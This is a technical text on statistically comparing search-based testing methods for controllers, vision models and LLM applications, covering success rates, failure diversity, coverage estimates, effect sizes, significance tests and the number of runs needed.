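Peltomäki and Porres proposed survival analysis as a standard way to compare search methods for controller testing, and believe they were the first to do so. For each method and problem, they report the success rate with a 95% confidence interval, the Kaplan–Meier curve, and the mean over successful runs. They compare the curves with the log-rank test.

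They applied this to the individual results of the 2023 competition, in which each tool made ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations. The official report had given only success rates and means over successful runs. In one of the harder problems, a neural network holds a magnet in the air at a set position. OGAN, Peltomäki and Porres's own tool, broke the requirement in seven of ten runs, and a rival tool, ARISTEO, did so in five. The confidence intervals, 0.42 to 0.93 for OGAN and 0.25 to 0.82 for ARISTEO, overlap for most of their length. Peltomäki and Porres conclude that the sample is too small to say with confidence that OGAN is better on this problem.

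Peltomäki and Porres also ran two versions of OGAN 50 times each, with a budget of 300 simulations. One version draws its starting inputs uniformly at random, and the other spreads them evenly over the range of each variable. The log-rank test gave a p-value below 0.05 on only one of 14 problems, the 120 speed limit, where the success rates were 82% and 70% and the p-value was 0.014. Neither version ever succeeded on one of the other problems, which leaves 13 usable comparisons. If the two versions were equally good, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.014 would be about one in six. Peltomäki and Porres reasonably conclude that the choice of starting inputs makes no significant difference overall.

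Their confidence intervals are too narrow when every run succeeds. A tool with nine successes in ten gets an interval from 0.64 to 0.99, but a tool with ten in ten gets one from 1.00 to 1.00, which would mean that it always succeeds. The calculation estimates uncertainty from the mix of successful and unsuccessful runs, so it gives zero uncertainty when all runs succeed. The exact interval for ten successes in ten is 0.69 to 1. OGAN has an interval from 1.00 to 1.00 on eight of the 11 problems in the 2023 data.

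## Counting different failures

The time to the first failure does not count anything a run finds afterwards. It is enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the target can fail. A team that has to repair the target needs to find different failures, because fixing one cause leaves the others in place. A varied set of failures also makes causes easier to find. For example, it may show that a car misses pedestrians mainly in sharp curves, where its camera's field of view is too narrow.

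A method that reaches its first failure quickly can do badly at finding different failures. Guided search creates new tests from the inputs with the lowest scores, so after one failure it tends to keep testing similar inputs. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, show one run in which an evolutionary search found 429 failures of an automated parking system, all close together. With the same budget, random sampling found only 89, but these were spread over much more of the region where the system fails.

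Two methods can have the same success rate but find different failures. In *Search-based Testing of Simulink Models with Requirements Tables* (2025), simulated annealing and uniform random sampling each found failures of one model in all ten runs, but the failures violated different requirements.

### Raw, distinct and covered failures

The *raw failure count* is the number of evaluations that fail. The number of *distinct failures* is the number left after the tester merges failures too similar to count separately. *Coverage of the failure region* describes how well the failures found represent all inputs that make the target fail, including those no search has found. All three measures should include only failures that re-testing confirms.

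Suppose two searchers, E and F, look for speeds between 0 and 100 km/h at which a braking system fails. Searcher E finds failures at 52, 57, 62, 67 and 72 km/h, and Searcher F finds them at 8, 9, 31, 90 and 92 km/h. The tester has also tried every multiple of 10 km/h in this range and found failures at 10, 30, 50, 60, 70 and 90 km/h.

| Invented data | E | F | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw failures | 5 | 5 | Neither |
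| Distinct failures, in cells 5 km/h wide | 5 | 3 | E |
| Distinct failures, in cells 25 km/h wide | 1 | 3 | F |
| Average distance from a known failing speed to the nearest failure found | 14.7 | 11.7 | F |

E ranks higher with narrow cells, which are appropriate if the failures at 52 and 72 have different causes, while F ranks higher with wide cells, which are appropriate if the failures share a cause. The data can't show whether they do, so the tester should choose the cell size before seeing the results and check whether the ranking holds for other sizes.

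### Deciding whether two failures differ

A *feature map* divides the inputs, or the target's behaviour, into cells and counts the cells that contain a failure. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* sorts collisions between self-driving cars by 8 points of impact, 11 ranges of relative speed and 11 ranges of angle, which gives 968 possible types. On a city map, the paper's own tool caused 53 collisions of 14 types, while a rival tool caused 30 collisions of 4 types, so the lead was proportionally larger in types than in total collisions. The fraction 14/968 means little, because some combinations may be physically impossible.

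With a *distance threshold*, a failure counts as new only if it is far enough from every failure already counted. This avoids cell boundaries, which can separate two nearly identical failures, but the total can depend on the order in which failures are counted. If the threshold is 20 km/h, E has two distinct failures when the tester starts at 52 and works upwards, but only one when the tester starts at 62.

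*Clustering* sorts failures into groups by similarity. It suits text, which has no natural grid, but the groups can change whenever new failures arrive.

Testers ideally want to count root causes, but finding them takes work. As a practical definition, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that a failure is new if the fixes for earlier failures would not prevent it. They require that, under any definition, adding failures to the record never turns a known failure into a new one. Clustering from scratch after every failure can break this rule by splitting an old group in two.

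*Invariant-Driven Automated Testing* (2026) cites earlier research observing that a single fault often produces failures in one connected area of the input space. Cells, distances and clusters can therefore stand in for causes, but only imperfectly, because one fault can also cause failures in separate areas and failures from different faults can overlap in the same area.

### The argument against Pareto search

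Many search methods minimise several scores at once. For the parking system, one score measures the distance between the car and a pedestrian, and the other measures the car's speed when they are closest. One input *dominates* another if it is at least as dangerous on every score and more dangerous on at least one. The inputs that no other input dominates form the *Pareto set*, which contains the best trade-offs between the scores.

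Sorokin and colleagues argue that a search for this set can't cover the failure region well:

1. The search minimises several scores and moves towards the Pareto set.
2. Failure corresponds to a range of scores, such as any distance below a limit combined with any speed above one. The failing combinations therefore have as many dimensions as there are scores. With two scores, they fill an area.
3. The best trade-offs lie on the edge of that area, so they have at least one dimension fewer. With two scores, they form a curve at most.
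4. If no score or input variable is redundant, the same is true of the inputs. The failing inputs fill a region with as many dimensions as there are input variables, and the Pareto set has at least one fewer.
5. A set with fewer dimensions than a region can't cover that region well.

Whether the last step holds depends on how far the failing inputs lie from the Pareto set, which varies with the target. The step doesn't follow from the number of dimensions alone. Any finite list of inputs, including the failures found by random sampling, has zero dimensions, but a long list can come close to every point in a region. A curve through the middle of a narrow region is also close to all of it.

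The step from scores to inputs can fail too. If the scores are flat, like those for the car's gear, a whole block of inputs can share the best values, and the Pareto set then contains the entire block.

The argument also covers only the inputs on which the search finally settles. A run tests many others on the way, and a tester can keep every failure among them. Sorokin and colleagues kept all the failures, so their results have to be judged separately from the argument.

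### Experiments on coverage

The parking problem has three input variables: the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian starts walking. Sorokin and colleagues tested all 15,625 combinations of 25 values for each variable and used the failing ones as a map of the failure region. Their coverage measure is the average distance from each of these failures to the nearest failure found in a run, so lower is better. In their illustration with two failure regions, finding a few failures in each region gives 0.163, while finding many in only one gives 0.237.

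They compared random sampling with the evolutionary method NSGA-II, the swarm method OMOPSO and a diversified NSGA-II, which rewards distance from earlier finds and replaces weak inputs with random ones. Each method made ten runs of 2,000 evaluations. The table shows average results for three definitions of failure, from loose to strict:

| Share of the 15,625 inputs that fail | Random | NSGA-II | Diversified NSGA-II | OMOPSO |
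|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6% | 0.073 | 0.231 | 0.153 | 0.106 |
| 0.6% | 0.171 | 0.338 | 0.243 | 0.326 |
| 0.4% | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.313 | 0.451 |

Under the loosest definition, every random run covered the region better than every run of NSGA-II. The second problem was to alter images of a handwritten 5 until a classifier misread them, with 20 starting images, ten runs and 1,000 evaluations per run. Random sampling did best on this problem under all three definitions. Across both problems, it was significantly better in 11 of 12 comparisons with NSGA-II or OMOPSO. The exception was the comparison with NSGA-II under the strictest parking definition (p = 0.084). Diversification closed about half of the gap between NSGA-II and random sampling but never put NSGA-II ahead.

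NSGA-II found its first failure after an average of 1.5, 4.5 and 3.4 iterations under the three parking definitions, compared with 5, 7 and 10 for random sampling. The first comparison is puzzling because random sampling should need about 1.3 iterations, not 5, if an iteration is one generation of 40 evaluations and 3.6% of inputs fail. NSGA-II's advantage is more believable under the stricter definitions.

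The coverage results apply mainly to problems where failures are fairly common. The measure weights all parts of the failure region equally, and uniform sampling spreads the failures it finds evenly across that region, so it has an advantage as long as it finds enough of them. In the digit problem, 18% to 27% of the inputs on the map failed. With the 120 speed limit, 15,000 random simulations found no failures, so random sampling would have covered none of the region. The digit search also minimised image brightness, which is not part of the definition of failure and may have drawn the search towards one corner of the region.

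Such a map is rarely practical. In the speed-limit problem, ten numbers describe a drive, and testing every combination of 25 values for each would take about 95 trillion simulations. The distances also give no direct information about causes, which Sorokin and colleagues did not analyse.

Without a map, researchers can pool the failures found by all methods as the reference. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) did this for chatbots and in-car assistants, with six two-hour runs per method in each of 18 configurations. It clustered the pooled failures by meaning and measured the share of clusters that each method reached. On GPT-4o with unsafe requests, plain guided search found 216 failures per run and reached 58% of the clusters, while random sampling found 77 and reached 76%. Averaged over all systems, plain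 guided search reached 72% and random sampling 78%. The better of two diversified versions of guided search also reached 78%, and it found more failures than random sampling in 16 of the 18 configurations.

To calculate these percentages, the researchers drew the same number of failures from every method in each configuration, matching the smallest number that any method had found. The percentages therefore measure the variety among a fixed number of failures, not the variety a tester gets in two hours. The 216 failures may well include more kinds than the 77, even though a sample of them is less varied. A tester who has to read every failure by hand should care about the variety in a fixed number, while one who can sort them automatically should care about the variety found in the full two hours.

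Comparing equal-sized samples of failures helps avoid mistaking a larger number of failures for a wider variety. *ProbeLLM* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.864 between a language model's error rate and its number of failure clusters, and treats the number of clusters as a sign of real diversity. But a model that makes more errors has more failures to sort, which alone can produce more clusters.

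Pooled clusters also leave out any kind of failure that every method missed, so a method with 100% coverage hasn't necessarily found every kind. Adding another method can bring new kinds into the pool and change the other methods' percentages.

### Discovery curves and pooled runs

A *discovery curve* plots the number of distinct failures found so far against the budget spent. It can keep rising after the first failure, when a convergence curve of scores adds little information. Under random sampling it usually rises steeply and then flattens as more of the failures found are repeats. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that existing catalogues of language-model errors give only final counts, which don't show whether the curve had flattened. Even a flat curve is ambiguous, because the search may have found every failure or may be stuck.

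With several runs, a tester can average the discovery curves or pool the finds. Suppose Searcher G and Searcher H each make three runs, and the numbers stand for kinds of failure:

| Invented data | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher G | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| Searcher H | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 7, 8 |

Method G finds 4 kinds of failure per run on average and method H finds 3, so G is better for a tester who makes one run. Over three runs, G finds 5 different kinds in total and H finds 8. The average per run doesn't show H's advantage over three runs because it doesn't measure whether different runs found the same kinds of failure.

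A pooled curve shows the expected number of kinds of failure found for any number of runs. If a kind appears in *y* of *n* runs, a random selection of *k* runs misses it with probability C(*n* − *y*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*). The expected number is the sum, over all kinds, of one minus this probability. For one, two and three runs, it is 4, 4.67 and 5 for G and 3, 5.67 and 8 for H, so H overtakes G at the second run. Pooled counts are comparable only if both methods had the same number of runs and the same budget.

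### What overlap says about unseen failures

G's three runs found almost all the same failures, which suggests that a fourth run would add little. H's runs found mostly different ones, so a fourth would probably find something new. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate how many species a survey has missed, and *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software testing.

The *Good–Turing estimate* of the chance that the next input reveals a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs. If we treat each input in turn as the last one, it counts as a discovery only if no other input revealed the same kind. Applied to whole runs, the estimate is 1/3 of a new kind in the next run of G and 7/3 in the next run of H.

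The total number of kinds can be estimated from those seen exactly once (*f*₁) and exactly twice (*f*₂). If *t* runs have found *S* kinds,

estimated total = *S* + ((*t* − 1) / *t*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

Many kinds seen only once suggest that many others remain unseen. The formula gives 5.3 for G and 24.3 for H. These figures are very rough because they come from only three runs. If one more of H's kinds had turned up in two runs, the estimate for H would have dropped to 14.

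The estimate also covers only the kinds of failure that the same method can find. G's estimated total of 5.3 cannot be the number of kinds in the target, since H has already found 8. Testers can therefore use overlap between runs of one method to judge whether that method has anything new left to find, but not whether the target has other failures. *Bayesian discovery of species in multiple areas* (2025) separates species that two areas share from those found in only one, and testers could use the same distinction to judge whether a second search method finds failures that the first misses.

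Böhme tried the estimates by running AFL, a program that alters files at random to make software crash, on an image-processing library. AFL found no crashes, so he counted distinct paths through the library's code instead. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them exactly once and 70 exactly twice, which gives an estimated total of about 6,370. After a day the estimate was about 5,200. AFL had found 5,392 paths by the end of the week, so the one-day estimate was certainly too low and the 12-hour estimate was probably too high.

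One likely reason is that the formulas assume independent draws with fixed probabilities, whereas AFL's guided search changes its probabilities as it goes. Using whole runs as the unit avoids this problem, because separate runs are independent even if the inputs within each are not. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose checking estimates based on periods within a single search by repeating the calculation with periods of a different length, such as 60 minutes instead of 15. If the estimated total changes a lot, it isn't reliable.

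Testers often use such estimates to decide when to stop, but if they check repeatedly, an estimate will eventually look low by chance. Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of a new kind of failure that remains valid however often the tester checks. The limit requires independent inputs drawn from the conditions of actual use, or a known way to correct for any difference from those conditions. A guided search usually provides neither, so a tester who wants this guarantee needs a separate random sample of realistic inputs.

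## Variation between runs, and tests of a difference

Whatever a tester measures, the result changes from run to run. "Variation" can mean the *spread* of a method, which is how much its results differ between runs, or the *uncertainty* of an estimate, which is how far the estimate may be from the true value. An example of uncertainty is how far the average of ten runs may be from the method's long-run average. More runs reduce the uncertainty but not the spread.

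The standard deviation measures the spread and the standard error measures the uncertainty of an average, so a result such as "100 ± 19" is ambiguous unless the paper names the measure. Clinical papers mostly report the standard deviation and basic science papers the standard error, according to *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025). Motulsky (2014) notes in *Common misconceptions about data analysis and statistics* that the range of one standard error around the mean is a 68% confidence interval for large samples but only a 58% interval for three observations. A 95% confidence interval avoids this problem because its confidence level does not depend on the sample size.

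The spread of a method's results also depends on the problem. *Learning to Assess the Reliability of Number-of-Runs Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (Gjorgjieva, Tuba and Eftimov, 2026) cites evidence that variation between runs can differ substantially between combinations of method and problem.

### When spread is a defect and when it is useful

A wide spread between runs is a disadvantage when the tester can make only one run, so Searcher A is safer than Searcher B for a single run of 100 evaluations.

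Variation between runs also makes it harder to check a repair. If developers fix the target and the next run finds nothing, the repair may have worked or the run may have found nothing by chance. If the observed success rates are the true ones, B finds nothing in 40% of runs even on the unrepaired target. The probability that every run on that target finds nothing falls below 5% after four runs of B or two of A.

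The same spread between runs is an advantage when a tester has several computers. Suppose the tester starts four runs at once, one per computer, and stops them all when one finds a failure. Only the fastest run counts, so it matters little if some of B's runs find nothing. With B, the probability that at least one run finds a failure within 15 evaluations is 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97%. The median time to the first failure is 5 evaluations per computer for B and 31 for A.

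### Measures of spread

The *standard deviation* is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, where the average is taken by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The *interquartile range* is the distance between the 25% and 75% quantiles, which span the middle half of the runs. A *tail quantile*, such as the 90% quantile, shows how bad the unlucky runs are.

Squaring the deviations gives extreme values a lot of weight. The five final scores used earlier, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 31, have a standard deviation of 12.3. If the last run had ended at 6, the standard deviation would be 1.6. The interquartile range is 2 in both cases.

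With skewed data, the standard deviation can also suggest impossible results. When one random input in a hundred fails, the number of tests to the first failure has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 99.5. If the results followed a bell curve, about 95% of them would lie within two standard deviations of the mean, from −99 to 299 tests. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles give the correct range, from 3 to 368 tests. *Problems with Using the Normal Distribution* lists published results with the same fault, including a running capacity of 700 ± 400 metres, which would imply that some subjects ran a negative distance.

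Quantiles can also be used when some runs are unsuccessful, because they depend only on the order of the results. The middle half of A's runs lies between 38 and 66 evaluations, so the interquartile range is 28. B's 25% quantile is 6 and its 75% quantile is above 100, so its interquartile range is more than 94. The standard deviation can't be calculated for either method without inventing values for the runs that found nothing.

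The interquartile range leaves out the slowest quarter of the runs, so a method that gets stuck in one run out of five can still have a very small interquartile range. Tail quantiles reveal such runs but need more data. With ten runs, there is a 35% chance that all of them fall below the true 90% quantile, which leaves the tester with no data on the slowest tenth.

### Counting the pairs

The *probability of superiority* is the chance that a randomly chosen run of one method beats a randomly chosen run of another, counting a tie as half a win. Of the 100 pairs of runs counted earlier, B won 60, A won 36 and 4 were ties, so B's probability of superiority is (60 + 2) / 100 = 0.62.

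*A Critique and Improvement of the CL Common Language Effect Size Statistics* (Vargha and Delaney, 2000) introduced this measure as A. It extends an earlier index, designed for normal distributions, to any results that can be put in order. Papers usually write it as Â₁₂, and many label an effect "small" from 0.56, "medium" from 0.64 and "large" from 0.71. By these labels, B's advantage is small.

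The *Mann-Whitney test* asks whether a count of pairs this uneven could easily arise by chance. It puts all 20 runs in order. B's successes take places 1 to 6 and A's take places 7 to 15. The five runs without a failure share places 16 to 20, so each gets the average, 18. A's places add up to 117. Arcuri and Briand give a formula that converts this sum into the probability that A takes longer:

(117/10 − 11/2) / 10 = 0.62

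If the two methods behaved identically, every way of dividing the places between them would be equally likely. The number of pairs that B wins would then average 50, with a standard deviation of about 13. B won 62, which is less than one standard deviation above that average, and the p-value is about 0.38.

Unsuccessful runs can all be tied for last place because every run had the same budget. If some runs had stopped earlier for other reasons, the tester would need survival methods such as the log-rank test.

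The probability of superiority doesn't measure how much faster one method is than the other. If one method always needs 10 evaluations and another always needs 11, the first has a probability of superiority of 1, which counts as a very large effect, although the difference hardly matters.

### Comparing the success rates

*Fisher's exact test* compares only the number of successes, here 9 in 10 against 6 in 10. Five of the 20 runs found nothing. If both methods had the same success rate, any five of the 20 runs would be equally likely to be the ones that failed. There are 15,504 ways to choose five runs from 20, and in 4,704 of them at least four of the five failed runs belong to the same method. The p-value is 4,704 / 15,504 = 0.30. Even with ten successes against five, it would only fall to 0.03.

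Arcuri and Briand recommend reporting the size of such a difference as an *odds ratio*. The odds of success are 9 to 1 for A and 6 to 4 for B, so the ratio is 9 / 1.5 = 6. If a method has no successes or no failures, the ratio is zero or infinite, so they suggest adding a small constant to each count. With a constant of 0.5, the ratio here is 4.4.

They also suggest applying the Mann-Whitney test to the successful runs alone if the success rates do not differ significantly. For A and B, this gives a p-value of 0.0004, because all of B's successes came before any of A's. The test correctly shows that B is faster when it succeeds, but it leaves out four failed runs for B and only one for A, and a p-value of 0.30 for the difference in success rates doesn't justify treating them as equal.

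### Why a large p-value does not show equality

A large p-value means that the data are compatible with no difference, but they may also be compatible with a big one. A standard 95% interval for A's lead over B in success rate runs from −8 to +60 percentage points, so the true rates may be equal, or A may succeed far more often.

Motulsky uses two simulated experiments to show how little we can learn from a p-value alone. Both have a p-value of about 0.6 and averages near 1,000. The first has 50 observations per group, and its interval for the difference runs from −30 to 50, which rules out anything but a small effect. The second has three observations per group and an interval from −177 to 277, so it leads to no useful conclusion.

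To show that two methods are practically equal, a tester has to decide beforehand what difference is too small to matter, such as 10 percentage points, and then show that the whole interval for the difference lies within that margin. The interval for A and B is far too wide for this.

### What each test compares

The hypothesis that a test tries to reject is its *null hypothesis*. Tests with different null hypotheses can disagree about the same data:

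| Test | Null hypothesis | Assumptions, besides independent runs | p-value for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher | The success rates are equal | None | 0.30 |
| Mann-Whitney | Each method is equally likely to win a pair | Under this hypothesis, the two distributions are the same | 0.38 |
| Welch's t-test | The mean numbers of evaluations spent are equal | The averages over the runs are roughly normal | 0.60 |
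| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | The distributions are the same | None | 0.05 |

The t-test here treats each run without a failure as 100 evaluations, so it compares evaluations used rather than the unknown times to a failure. Welch's version allows the two methods to have different spreads. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two run-time distributions. After 15 evaluations, B had found a failure in 60% of its runs and A in none, which explains the low p-value. A tester who ran all four tests and reported only the Kolmogorov-Smirnov result would mislead readers.

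The Mann-Whitney test compares medians only under an extra assumption, such as that the two distributions have the same shape and one is shifted. Many papers treat it as a comparison of medians regardless. *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* gives counterexamples to this reading. Fay and Proschan (2010), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney or t-test?*, explain that the same p-value can be interpreted in several ways, depending on the set of assumptions.

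Fagerland (2012), in *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies*, showed the problem with simulated data. The two groups came from skewed distributions with equal means and equal medians, but one had a standard deviation 10% larger. With 1,000 observations per group, the Mann-Whitney test found a significant difference in 99% of trials for one type of distribution and 28% for another. The t-test did so in about 5%, as it should when the means are equal. The Mann-Whitney test had correctly detected that, when one observation is taken from each group, the same group has the larger value in slightly more than half of the pairs, but most researchers want to know something else.

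Even without such a mistake, a small p-value may not justify the claim that one method is better. If the null hypothesis is that the distributions are the same, rejecting it shows only that they differ. *Who gives Direction to Statistical Testing?* (Schlag, 2015) surveyed 32 economics papers that used rank tests, and all of them made the stronger claim without the additional assumptions it requires.

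### Means or ranks

One method can have the lower mean while another has the higher probability of superiority. Suppose random sampling needs 100 evaluations on average and another method always needs exactly 85. Random sampling has the higher mean but is faster in 57% of pairs of runs, because its typical run is short and a few very long runs raise its average. The mean is more useful to a tester who will search hundreds of targets one after another, since it determines the total time, while the probability of superiority is more useful to someone who will make a single run and only wants to be first.

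Arcuri and Briand make the same point with an example that doesn't quite work. Their method's times are normally distributed, with a mean of 85 and the same standard deviation as random sampling, so about a fifth of them would be negative. The method would also be faster in slightly more than half of the pairs, so both tests would favour it. The tests conflict when the method's times vary little.

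Arcuri and Briand prefer the Mann-Whitney test for randomised search because the times are often far from normal. Fagerland prefers the t-test for large studies because averages over many observations are close to normal even when the data are skewed. Fagerland considers rank tests most useful in small studies, and most comparisons of search methods have ten to thirty runs, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Fagerland also wanted to compare means, while Arcuri and Briand wanted to know which method is more likely to be faster.

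Some researchers check whether their results look normal before choosing a test. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* did this with ten runs per method, choosing between a comparison of means and a rank test. Fagerland strongly advises against this practice, and Arcuri and Briand warn that it increases false positives. A normality check misses most departures from normality with ten runs, and detects even trivial ones with thousands. The practice can also lead researchers to compare means on one problem and ranks on the next.

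### Permutation tests and bootstrap intervals

A *permutation test* lets the tester choose any measure of difference, such as the gap between two 90% quantiles. The tester pools the 20 results, splits them into two new groups of ten, and recalculates the difference. There are 184,756 possible splits, and the p-value is the share that produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. With more runs, a few thousand random splits are enough. The test does not require normally distributed results, but it assumes that the labels "A" and "B" would be interchangeable if there were no real difference. Its null hypothesis is therefore that the two distributions are the same, even if the tester is comparing means.

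The *bootstrap* produces an interval instead of a p-value. The tester draws ten runs at random from A's ten, allowing repeats, does the same for B, and recalculates the measure. The tester repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For B's probability of superiority, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.9, so the advantage labelled "small" could be a large advantage for either method.

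The bootstrap treats the observed runs as if they were the whole distribution. It can't produce a run slower than the slowest one observed, so it is unreliable for tail quantiles when there are few runs. When every run succeeds, it also gives an interval of zero width for the success rate, like the intervals of Peltomäki and Porres.

Related observations also have to be resampled together. *When the Score Becomes the Target* (2026), a study of driving models, calculated intervals from 2,000 resamples of individual traffic scenes. It then recalculated them by resampling entire driving logs, because scenes from the same log are related. The log-based intervals included zero for four of the changes it examined.

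*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) ran 30 searches for each configuration and simulated the output of each search twice. This gave 60 simulator evaluations but only 30 independent searches. A test that treated the 60 results as independent would produce p-values that are too small. Averaging the two simulations of each search avoids this.

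### Should papers report tests or effect sizes?

A significance test makes researchers consider whether chance could explain their result. If they fix the test and the threshold in advance, it also limits how often they will report a difference that doesn't exist. This protection is useful when a decision depends on the result, such as whether to replace an established search method with a new one.

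A 5% significance threshold gives weaker protection against false results than many people think. Motulsky imagines 1,000 experiments in which only 100 of the effects are real and the test detects 80% of those. The test will find 80 real effects and 45 false ones (5% of the other 900), so 36% of the significant results are false. If most new search methods are no better than the old ones, comparisons of new methods with old ones will have a similar problem.

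Arcuri and Briand add that a tester has to choose a method whatever the p-value is. If two methods need the same resources, it makes sense to pick the one that did better, even at a p-value of 0.06.

An effect size with an interval supports these decisions better. It shows how large the difference may be in either direction and usually also indicates whether the difference is significant. If a 95% interval for the probability of superiority includes 0.5, the difference is not significant at the 5% level. Motulsky recommends always showing the interval and considers the p-value optional. Intervals don't prevent selective reporting, though, since a researcher can still choose the most favourable effect size after seeing the data.

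The best default is to report an effect size with its interval and the p-value of one test chosen in advance. For A and B, a plot of all 20 runs is even more informative, because no single effect size shows that each run of B either succeeds very quickly or fails.

### Many comparisons

If a tester compares two equally good methods on 20 problems, with one test at the 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Testing the same comparison repeatedly as data are added also raises the chance of a false positive. Motulsky simulated experiments with two identical groups and added five observations to each group whenever the result was not yet significant. After at most two additions, 13% of the experiments had reached significance, instead of 5%.

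The simplest remedy is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Holm's correction* gives the same protection and never finds fewer differences. It compares the smallest p-value with the threshold divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with the threshold divided by one less than that number, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large. Suppose the threshold is 0.05 and three tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.015 and 0.03. Bonferroni compares each with 0.0167, so the first two count as significant. Holm compares them with 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05 respectively, so all three count as significant.

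The number of tests grows quickly with the number of methods. Comparing one new method with nine others takes nine tests, while comparing all ten with each other takes 45, which lowers the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0056 to 0.0011. *Recent Trends in the Use of Statistical Tests* (2020) observes that in a competition with many algorithms, the correction makes differences between them harder to find.

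Arcuri and Briand advise against the Bonferroni correction. If two tests both give p-values of 0.04, the correction makes both results non-significant, and a researcher may be tempted to publish only one of them, uncorrected. They recommend printing every p-value so that readers can apply a correction themselves. *When the Score Becomes the Target* instead fixed the groups of tests for Holm's correction and counted every test, including those left out of its tables, so omitting a result did not weaken the correction. This is the better solution when a paper claims that a method works on particular problems, because few readers will do the correction themselves.

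### Average ranks

To summarise results across many problems, researchers often rank all methods on each problem and average the ranks. The *Friedman test* checks whether the average ranks differ more than chance would explain. Ranks let researchers combine problems with different scales, but they have a serious flaw. In *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?*, Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2015) demonstrate this flaw with an invented case.

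Two methods, P and Q, each beat the other on ten of 20 data sets by the same margin, so a direct comparison gives a p-value of 1. The researchers then add three more methods. Where Q beats P, all three new methods rank between them, so Q leads by four places. Where P beats Q, none of them does, so P leads by one place. With 5 as the best rank, Q's average is now 3.5 and P's is 2. This gap of 1.5 exceeds the roughly 1.4 required by the usual test for average ranks, so the difference between P and Q now counts as significant, although neither method has changed.

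This can happen without intent to deceive. Suppose a paper compares its new method with an established one and includes three weaker variants of its own. When the new method wins on a problem, the variants may all rank between the two, so it leads by four places. When it loses, the variants may rank last, so it trails by one. If it wins on only half of the problems, it still leads by 1.5 places on average.

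Benavoli and colleagues recommend comparing two methods at a time and correcting for the number of pairs. The *sign test* uses only the number of problems on which each method wins. The *Wilcoxon signed-rank test* also uses the sizes of the differences and detects more differences, but it assumes that they are symmetrically distributed. Neither result depends on which other methods are in the study.

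However, pairwise comparisons may not produce an overall order. Suppose the runs of Searcher J take 2, 4 and 9 evaluations, those of K take 1, 6 and 8, and those of L take 3, 5 and 7. K is faster than J in five of the nine possible pairs of runs, L is faster than K in five, and J is faster than L in five. Their means don't rank them either, because all three are 5.

### Opposite results on single problems

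An overall comparison can also hide that a method improves results on some problems and worsens them on others. In *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested two models that identify objects for an underwater robot. Their evolutionary search, MetaVLM, looks for slight changes to an image, such as a small rotation, that greatly change the model's answer. They compared it with random search on 30 images, with ten runs per method, and used the Mann-Whitney test on each image.

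On the model CLIP, MetaVLM was significantly better on 16 images and worse on one. On BLIP, it was better on 11, worse on 7, and not significantly different on 12. The paper calls this a moderate advantage in its detailed results, but its introduction describes MetaVLM as significantly more effective than random search, without distinguishing between the models.

Chance can't explain the mixed result on BLIP. If the two methods were equally good on every image, 30 tests would produce about 1.5 significant differences, but there were 18. Most of the seven losses are therefore probably as real as the wins. With a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/30, only four of the reported p-values remain significant, two in each direction. Eleven wins against seven losses is weak evidence about images in general, since 18 tosses of a fair coin produce a split at least that uneven 48% of the time.

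*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* reports a milder case. In one simulator, its tool triggered significantly more interactions between cars than the comparison tool, with a large effect, and its maps of the interactions also show more types. In the other simulator, the two tools triggered similar numbers of interactions, and the comparison tool covered slightly more types, perhaps because it used more cars per scenario.

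A table of the effect size and interval for each problem makes such reversals visible. For BLIP, a tester could then look for what the seven images have in common and use random search on similar images.

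## How many runs are needed

Ten runs per method is a common choice, but in the invented data it left most questions about Searcher A and Searcher B unanswered. The number of runs needed depends on what the tester measures, how small a difference still matters and how often the tester can accept a wrong answer. If the values observed for A and B were their true long-run values, a tester would need about 10 runs of each for one comparison and over 270 for another.

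### The smallest p-value a study can reach

With very few runs, a significant result is impossible however much the methods differ. The Mann-Whitney test gives its smallest p-value when every run of one method beats every run of the other. In the earlier example with three runs each, this was 2/20. With *n* runs each, there are C(2*n*, *n*) ways to divide the finishing places instead of 20, so

smallest two-sided p-value = 2 / C(2*n*, *n*)

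| Runs per method | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 0.10 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.0006 |

Fisher's exact test has the same floor, which it reaches when one method always succeeds and the other never does.

Many studies are close to this limit. *AdaStop* (Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues, 2023) looked at the reinforcement learning papers from a major machine learning conference in 2022. Of the 18 that used a popular set of simulated robots, 11 used only three to five runs, and three used more than ten.

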